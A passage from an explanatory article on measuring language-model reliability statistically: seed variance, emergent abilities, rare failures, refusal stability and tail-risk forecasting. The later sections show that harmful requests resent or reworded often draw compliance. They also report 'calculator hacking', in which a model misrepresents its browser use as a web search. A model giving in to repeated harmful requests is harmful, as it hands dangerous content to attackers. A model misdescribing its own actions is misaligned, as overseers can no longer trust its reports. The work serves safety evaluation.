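Other experiments give a similar range. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve coding. Its standard deviations across three seeds were about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. Greedy decoding can widen the spread, as it did for the looping model that Jiang and colleagues tested.

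### Clusters of success and failure

A steady benchmark average can still include a skill that some training runs learn and others don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for such skills by training hundreds of small models. For one task, addition, they trained models from 200 seeds at each model size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

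At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one that coped with the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the mean accuracy rose fairly gradually, but the mode (the most common result) leapt from low to high. If a share π of runs succeeds, with average accuracy μ_s, and the rest have average accuracy μ_f, then

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \pi\mu_s + (1-\pi)\mu_f$$

Here is an invented example in which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%.

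| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No model of any size scores 45%. A laboratory that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, at a size that depends on the random seeds. It has a 41% chance of seeing accuracy go both up and down as the models grow.

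Zhao and colleagues show both a sudden jump and a steady climb among the 250 seeds of their other arithmetic task, counting. They picked the two most extreme curves, which show that both shapes occur, but not how often. Seed 93 at one model size is also unrelated to seed 93 at another, because the models have different numbers of weights to initialize. A "single-seed" curve is therefore a series of independent draws, and it jumps where the draws happen to switch clusters. This differs from the per-seed cliffs in sampling, where a single random number has a definite threshold.

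Some changes were abrupt. Models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer counting sequences, whatever the model's width. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or, in the experiment on width, two attention heads per layer (units that each apply attention separately). Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. They are well below the size at which most runs succeed.

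Mean accuracy can also fall while successful runs improve. In counting, the successful runs kept getting better as the models were made wider, but mean accuracy fell at first because fewer runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 80 different resets per mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, some scored near 0% while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

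Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test. The models near 0% never produced a valid answer letter, so the clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from those that hadn't.

A third experiment tested how models form English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Even the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80% once one tenth of the varied training sentences favoured the correct rule, and individual seeds were still split between 0% and 80–100%. Averaging over seeds therefore often, but not always, smooths a curve.

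### The dispute over emergent abilities

These clusters bear on an older argument about why language models seem to acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on short sums until it reached 13 billion parameters. They argue that if accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then rises sharply, nobody can predict the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

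Treating that scale as a fixed threshold also assumes that a second training run at the same size would give about the same result. This assumption cannot be tested with a plot that has only one model per size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept that the scores jump but blame the marking. They first assume that the chance of getting one token right improves smoothly with the number of parameters, N. Exact-match scoring then raises that chance to the power L, the number of tokens in the answer:

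$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right]^{L}$$

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If the accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the exact-match score for five tokens goes from 3% to 33% to 77%.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong tokens, and the sudden jumps between model sizes became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because the percentage depends partly on how many tasks use those metrics.

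Wei and colleagues partly anticipated the objection, noting that a model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays at chance. They thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. For another family of models, LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probability of the right option.

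Zhao and colleagues challenge the assumption that models improve smoothly. If all-or-nothing marking created the clusters, a continuous measure should merge them, so they measured the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The Qwen2.5-0.5B models trained with 10% MMLU questions still formed clusters on this measure. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The loss on the training mixture, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

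For addition, they used the loss on the worst token in each answer, because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. This loss is continuous, but it arguably brings back some of the all-or-nothing marking, since one bad token still determines the result. The MMLU result doesn't depend on using the worst token.

Some small models already succeed, which is evidence against a fixed scale at which each ability appears. Model size may instead change how often training succeeds. But the clusters of results across seeds don't prove that GPT-3's jumps in ability came from luck in training, since nobody has trained hundreds of copies of GPT-3.

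Other evidence also suggests that some jumps remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds them on MMLU and a similar Chinese test once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level. Madaan and colleagues saw one while training a 13-billion-parameter model, after about 800 billion tokens. But models may learn something quite narrow in such a jump. Madaan's ten smaller models had some of the knowledge before they could use the answer letters, averaging 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter and 37.5% when the program compared the probabilities of the answers' texts.

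The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 5,700 models that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This result is consistent with abilities improving smoothly, but also with random jumps, which would blur together in a plot of so many different models.

The dispute has narrowed but continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

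### Sudden gains and attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps inside the Pythia models, using ten initialisations at each of the five sizes. In one task, the prompt gave a string of numbers, then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size succeeded by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Models began to succeed at random points in training, though larger models did so earlier on average.

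In the last saved copy of the model before it succeeded, two attention heads spread their weight fairly evenly. In the first copy after it succeeded, one head gave most of its weight to the previous token, and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later copy's attention patterns on the earlier copy without changing its weights. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer, which is stronger evidence than the patterns and the improvement appearing at the same time. In a separate artificial task, nudging a small model's attention towards the right pattern let it learn in under 1,000 steps what it had barely begun to learn after 10,000.

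"Sudden" here means within 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Most saved copies of the model were 1,000 steps apart. Each main test used a single prompt because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. A score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually, as an average over seeds does.

### Whether larger models agree

The clearest evidence of clusters comes from models far smaller than those companies now sell. The Pythia tasks are elementary, and the Qwen experiment is only a partial substitute for new training runs. Its 80 models shared all the weights that Zhao and colleagues didn't reset, which could hide differences that full retraining would produce. Resetting the last layers could also create instability that doesn't occur in ordinary training.

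Larger models were often more consistent. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, every copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around or above chance, while the copies of the 0.5B model split into clusters. But the larger model went through the training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not fully explain the difference. Copies of the larger model also split when the share of MMLU questions was lower. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the token probabilities of larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

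On the grammar task, by contrast, most three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but some applied a different rule from the others.

Clusters can also appear when a developer fine-tunes a model. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), success rates on the hardest task clustered around 9% and 80%, but there were only ten runs, and the dip test gave p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the sample of training data and from differences between runs that neither seed nor data explained, so a developer who varied only the seed would have underestimated the risk.

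### What a buyer of one model can learn

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of the language model BERT so that researchers could study the procedure, whereas a buyer mostly needs to know about the particular model they are buying.

Suppose that in a study of many seeds, 80% of runs learn a certain skill and then succeed on 90% of tasks, while the other 20% never succeed. If the developer shipped a run chosen at random, the buyer can estimate a 20% risk that their model lacks the skill, but can't determine from the study whether it does.

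A short test of five independent tasks can show whether a model has the skill, because a model without it would fail all five every time, while a model with it would do so only once in 100,000 tries. After that test, the 20% figure hardly matters for this skill. It still helps in deciding which skills to test, because a skill that only some seeds produce needs a direct check even if the model's benchmark score looks normal.

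Developers may also choose among several runs. If they train three and release the one that is best at this skill, the risk falls from 20% to 0.8%. If they choose by an overall benchmark score, the risk may not fall at all, since runs with the same score can differ on the skill. A buyer who doesn't know how the developer chose can't assume the risk is 20%.

The study matters again when the developer trains a replacement from scratch. If the new run is an independent draw from the same procedure, there is a 16% chance that the old model has the skill and the new one lacks it, and a 16% chance of the reverse. These figures don't apply to an update that only fine-tunes the old weights, because the updated model isn't independent of the old one.

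Variation between seeds also makes claims about a training method harder to support. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. Buyers choosing between two finished models can test both on their own tasks. But if a seller claims that a new training method is better, and that the next model will therefore be better too, one good model is weak evidence, and the buyer should ask for results from several training runs.

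## Rare failures and unstable refusals

Five test tasks can show whether a model has a skill, but not whether it fails once in 10,000 uses. Failures that rare still matter if each one has serious consequences, and an average describes them badly.

Two hypothetical systems have the same average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The spread-out system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it is used, whatever the input. The concentrated system always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the others. If each of 10,000 customers has a different request and repeats the same request once a day for a year, both systems should produce about 365 failures. About 358 customers would see a failure from the spread-out system, nearly all of them only once, while a single customer would see all 365 failures from the concentrated system.

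But the spread-out system may be more dangerous if the failure is a harmful answer that someone wants. Anyone who repeats a harmful request to it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the answer, whereas with the concentrated system they would have to find the one request that works.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The limit is where

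$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record of 300 trials limits the failure rate to about 1%, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. If one of the trials fails, the same limit takes about 474,000.

The evaluator has to draw independent trials from the requests that the limit is supposed to cover. Sending one prompt 300,000 times under frozen settings amounts to a single trial, while sending it with fresh randomness each time gives 300,000 trials of that prompt only.

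Many evaluations fall in between, such as one that runs 1,000 prompts 300 times each. If every prompt has the same failure rate, the runs count as 300,000 trials and the limit is 1 in 100,000. If each prompt either always fails or never does, they count as only 1,000 trials and the limit is about 1 in 333. An evaluator who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth can rely only on the weaker limit.

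### Searching for inputs that fail

Engineers call a success rate of 99.999% "five nines". In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating the corresponding failure rate to within about 10% takes some 10 million runs with ordinary sampling. They reduce the number of runs by concentrating on inputs where the model is likely to fail.

They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates in which the names, nouns and numbers vary, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered by majority vote, which removes many random errors and leaves the repeatable ones.

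The remaining failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values. The model failed about 25 times as often as its average when that fraction came up. In a problem about sweetened drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the recipe's share of water was one cup, which the model tended to convert unnecessarily into teaspoons.

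Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method. The search begins by drawing every variable uniformly from its list of values. After each batch of problems, it counts how often each value appears among the failures and moves the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, it mixes the result with some uniform sampling, so that no input becomes impossible. It then corrects for the bias towards hard problems:

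$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(Z_i)\,\frac{P(Z_i)}{Q(Z_i)}$$

Here M is the number of problems drawn, f(Z) is 1 if the model fails on problem Z and 0 otherwise, P is the original probability of drawing Z, and Q is the new one. If the search makes a problem 20 times as likely as before, a failure on it counts as one twentieth of a failure. This correction is called importance sampling.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. The largest reduction was for Gemini on a fruit-harvesting problem, with 16 votes per answer. With four votes, the reduction on the same problem almost vanished. No other combination of model and template had more than about a 17-fold reduction, and a few had almost none.

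The failure rates differed widely between models and between templates. These are some of the results with 16 votes:

| Problem | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish attached to a larger fish | 0.025% | 0.033% | 0.061% |
| Rolling a die | 2.55% | 0.34% | 7.21% |
| Popping popcorn | 0.37% | 2.59% | 4.47% |
| Eggs on trays | 0.16% | none seen | none seen |

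All three models are more than 99.9% accurate on the fish problem, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. On the egg problem, gpt-oss-20b fails more often than Qwen, so neither model is more reliable on both.

Where they saw no failures, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, which assumes a million independent trials. But they drew those trials from saved answers to only about 100,000 problems, so many were repeats. One vote on each of 100,000 problems would support only a limit ten times as high. (The saved answers might justify a lower one if the votes were lopsided, but that needs a different calculation.)

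The templates also leave out most of what users vary. Every version of a problem has the same sentences, so the test can't reveal a failure caused by a rewording, a spelling mistake or an irrelevant detail. The names and numbers are drawn uniformly from short lists, so the rates apply to those lists, not to real requests. Because the search adjusts each variable separately, it is less efficient when a failure requires a particular combination of values.

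The search also can't start until ordinary sampling has found a failure, which takes 100,000 draws on average for a model that is 99.999% reliable. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by studying failures that come in degrees, such as excessively long answers. Their method keeps the prompts with the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a tenth of the final set exceeds the danger level, the estimated probability is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. This can take as few as 200 runs. However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

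### Refusals that change with the seed

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators often check each request only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in 2025) tests how much the result of a single check depends on chance. The experiment ran 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels on different runs.

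For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a smaller number of runs gives the same label as the majority of all five seeds:

| | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run agrees | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Majority of three runs agrees | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Prompts with more than one label | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The last row uses a different judge from the other two. The single run agrees with the majority partly because it is one of the five runs that determine it.

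High agreement also doesn't mean that the model is safe. Suppose a model refuses a request under four seeds and complies under the fifth. The majority label is "refusal", and a single run agrees with it 80% of the time. The majority of any three of the five runs always agrees with it, because at least two of the three are refusals. Taking more runs therefore improves agreement while hiding the harmful response. If the true compliance rate is 20%, someone who sends the request five times has a 67% chance of getting the model to comply at least once. A safety test should report how often the model complies, which a majority label leaves out.

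Larsen calculates that for prompts with at least one full compliance, an attacker would need a median of two tries. That median covers only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. The others aren't necessarily safe, since 20 responses without a compliance are still consistent with a compliance rate of up to 14%.

Some of the instability concerns requests that are only mildly harmful. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. About 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. These figures are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and the unstable prompts in the reported categories add up to more than the overall total. The judge also adds noise, since its labels varied for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times at temperature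 0.

Testing a model with greedy decoding can miss harmful answers that the same model gives when sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical systems because they give steadier results, but greedy decoding repeats a harmful answer as consistently as a refusal.

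These increases depend heavily on the accuracy of the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of completely safe requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer among 10,000 samples. The lower figure for Phi-4 suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Phi-4's answers, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and use importance sampling to correct for the change. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

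Another model also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. A very low probability for one wording therefore gives little reassurance to a developer who has to consider all of them.

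### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of those billions will be from the test requests that came closest to failing. For each test request, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with p = 0.001 usually looks safe when run once, but its p indicates how close the model is to failing.

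They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, suggests that near the top of many distributions, the share of queries S(ψ) that exceed a given score follows a simple law:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of n queries should lie roughly where S = 1/n, which gives

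$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

with positive constants C and c. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is 0.6:

| Number of queries | log₁₀ of worst probability | Worst probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1.6% |
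| 100,000 | −1.08 | 8.3% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows and forecast the other two. From the forecast, the developer would expect some query to draw a harmful answer about once in 12 tries, even if no answer in the test was harmful.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but leaves out other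 ways of giving the same information.

A deployment can also produce a harmful answer when no single query is especially likely to cause one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

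Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace errors in the worst-query forecast to three sources. The first is luck in which queries reach the top of the test set, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature, since the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The third and most worrying is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries and the forecast can be far too low.

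Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They used the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer underestimates because they generated all their queries about each substance from a single instruction, which made the queries more alike than real traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail fits the line better, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

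Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for "unseen" queries. But they split their reworded requests at random between the test set and the simulated deployment, so nearly every unseen query was a new wording of a request already in the test set. A split like this can't test what happens when users make a new kind of request.

Replaying real conversations makes it less likely that a test misses whole kinds of request. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with the rates after release. Across several releases, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating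 deployment* (2026).

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test and real environments, which engineers can reduce.

Rare failures are harder to measure because this method counts failures instead of extrapolating from near misses. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

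## How to report the reliability of a deployed system

A reliability test should keep fixed whatever is fixed in deployment and resample whatever varies there. If a company runs its system with greedy decoding, the evaluator should also use greedy decoding and vary the requests, which will vary in use. If the system draws fresh randomness for each call, the test should too.

Testing under the wrong settings can cause larger errors than testing too little. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent, DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. If the deployed agent runs at temperature 1, an evaluator who tests it at temperature 0 to get steadier results would underestimate its solve rate by 11 percentage points, and more runs would not correct the error.

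Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should sample several answers per question because people use language models with randomness switched on. That is right for most hosted models, but by the same reasoning, a system that uses greedy decoding should be tested with greedy decoding. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0 over 50 samples per question and scored 24.8 with greedy decoding, so the sampled score would overstate how well a product using greedy decoding performs.

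The test should also run on the servers that customers will use. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), repeating a request with the same seed gave the same answer in all 34 cases on the researchers' own server, but in none of the four cases on a hosted model. Four cases is a very small sample, but providers themselves promise only a best effort at repeatable answers.

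| Deployment | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | New random draws on every run | Average success rate, and the success probability of each task |
| Fixed seed | The seed that customers will get | Share of tasks that work, and a list of those that fail |
| Greedy decoding | Greedy decoding, with several wordings per task | Share of tasks solved under every wording, and a list of those never solved |
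| Retries allowed | As many attempts as the product makes | pass@k, and the harm that failed attempts do |
| Every attempt must succeed | Repeated runs of each task | pass^k, with k set by how often a user repeats the task |
| One model serving many users | The model that shipped, on each group's own requests | Success rate of each group, including the worst-off |

If the operator hasn't chosen a seed yet, the evaluator should test many and report the spread, including the worst.

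### Intervals for different questions

A score needs a margin of error, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to predict. Zhang and colleagues cover the score on new tasks of the same kind. In their two-level, or hierarchical, model, the success probabilities of n tasks come from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the evaluator runs each task k times. The average over all runs then has the variance already given for new tasks, which in their notation is

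$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term comes from chance within tasks and the second from differences between tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. Zhang and colleagues estimate σ² from the spread of the observed success rates, which already includes some chance variation from having only k runs. Their formula therefore counts part of that variation twice and makes the interval slightly too wide. A simpler method, which clusters the margin of error by task, is to calculate each task's success rate and divide the variance of those n rates by n.

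Another evaluator may instead want to know what score a repeat of the same test would give. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use a prediction interval for this. If n runs of the whole benchmark have mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the mean of n′ further runs should fall within

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}}$$

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs with scores of 80, 81 and 82, s is 1 and t is 4.3. The average of the next three runs should then be within 3.5 points of 81, and a single further run within 5. With ten runs t drops to 2.26, so the first few repeats help most.

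Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 and a fixed seed, because three repeats are then usually enough for an interval less than one point wide. But on their larger benchmark, these settings raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, from 55% to 59%. A narrow interval around 59% doesn't help a customer who will use the default settings. If the seed makes every repeat identical, s is zero however much the score varies across other wordings or tasks.

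Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, take a Bayesian approach. For marks of 0 and 1, they begin by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each task. After c_i successes in N runs, their estimate for task i is m_i, and the benchmark estimate μ is the average over M tasks:

$$m_i = \frac{c_i+1}{N+2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i, \qquad \sigma_\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M^2(N+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i(1-m_i)$$

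The same approach works for marks with more than two levels, such as partial credit or refusal. Unlike the usual margin of error, its margin never shrinks to zero after a perfect record. But it covers only the tasks tested and doesn't account for chance in which tasks were chosen.

The starting assumption makes the estimate too low for a very reliable system. Suppose a system passes all 2,500 runs, five on each of 500 tasks. Each m_i is 6/7, so the estimate is 85.7%, with a 95% interval from 84.6% to 86.8%. Making the assumption separately for each of 500 tasks amounts to assuming in advance that their average success probability is close to 50%. An evaluator can avoid this by estimating from the data how success probabilities are spread across tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a publication from NIST, the US standards agency, do this with generalized linear mixed models,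 which also estimate how hard each task is.

The distortion does not change the ranking of two models with equal numbers of runs, because it preserves the order of their averages. Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between two estimates by its standard deviation, √(σ_μ² + σ_μ′²), and treat a result of 1.645 as 95% confidence in the order. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, it took about 199 runs of every question to reach that confidence.

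They also recommend dropping pass@k, since rankings based on it take longer to settle. On one competition test, the average needed about 44 runs per question and the best version of pass@k about 70. But they judged both against the ranking by average success after 80 runs, which favours the average. Pass@k also measures something different from the average. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average but differed by 23 points on pass@20, so a buyer who can retry needs pass@k even if it takes more runs to estimate.

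### A further task or a further repeat

Zhang and colleagues' formula also shows how to spend a testing budget. Suppose a system has an average of 0.8, and its variance of 0.16 divides equally between and within tasks. An evaluator can afford 1,000 runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 points |

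A new task is always worth more than a repeat here, because repeats reduce only the first term of the variance. But someone has to write each task and check its answer. If a task costs a to prepare and each run costs b, the most precise average for the money comes from

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{a}{b}}$$

runs per task. In this example, if preparing a task costs as much as 25 runs, the best choice is five runs each.

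Repeated runs are more useful to a customer who will only ever send 40 particular requests, because testing new tasks doesn't measure reliability on those. The evaluator also needs repeats to estimate pass^k or to find unstable tasks. But if the system is frozen, a second run of the same prompt measures only numerical noise, so it is more useful to run another task or wording.

### The same random numbers for two models

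When an evaluator compares two models, part of the difference is luck in the random draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues reduce it by coupled generation, which means running both models with the same seed. For a single task, write R and R′ for the two models' marks. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}[R-R'] = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}[R-R'] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}[R,R']$$

Sharing helps if the models tend to succeed under the same seeds. If one model succeeds on 80% of seeds and the other on 76%, the variance of the difference is 0.34 with separate draws. In the best case, where the weaker model succeeds only when the stronger one does, it falls to 0.04, and the evaluator needs about a ninth of the runs. (The paper states the formula for a whole benchmark. There the covariance also includes shared difficulty, which separate runs on the same questions already exploit, so the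 printed version overstates the gain.)

In experiments, coupling reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. It takes no extra computing and should work best for closely related models, such as a model and its quantized version. The basic method assumes that both models have the same vocabulary.

Coupling can also change a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, however many samples the evaluator takes. In this invented example, a model wins a comparison if it is right and its opponent is wrong. Model B is a fine-tuned copy of A and, when they share a seed, is right only if A is. Model C is unrelated to both, so sharing a seed with it has no effect.

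| Model | Success rate | Average win rate, separate draws | Average win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25.5% | 13.9% |
| B | 58% | 24.1% | 12.5% |
| C | 57% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

Sharing turns most contests between A and B into ties, so C moves from last place to first. Counting each tie as half a win would restore the original order in this example. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in such rankings may result from the randomness. A buyer who will use only one of the models can avoid the problem by comparing success rates.

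### A worked report

An invented company runs a support assistant on its own servers with an open model and greedy decoding. Its evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from last quarter's customer requests and collects ten wordings of each. Most come from real messages, and a person checks that the rest keep the same meaning. Each of the 2,000 prompts then runs three times on the production software, during normal traffic. These are the results of the first run:

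| Wordings solved, out of 10 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 130 |
| 9 | 30 |
| 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 0 | 12 |

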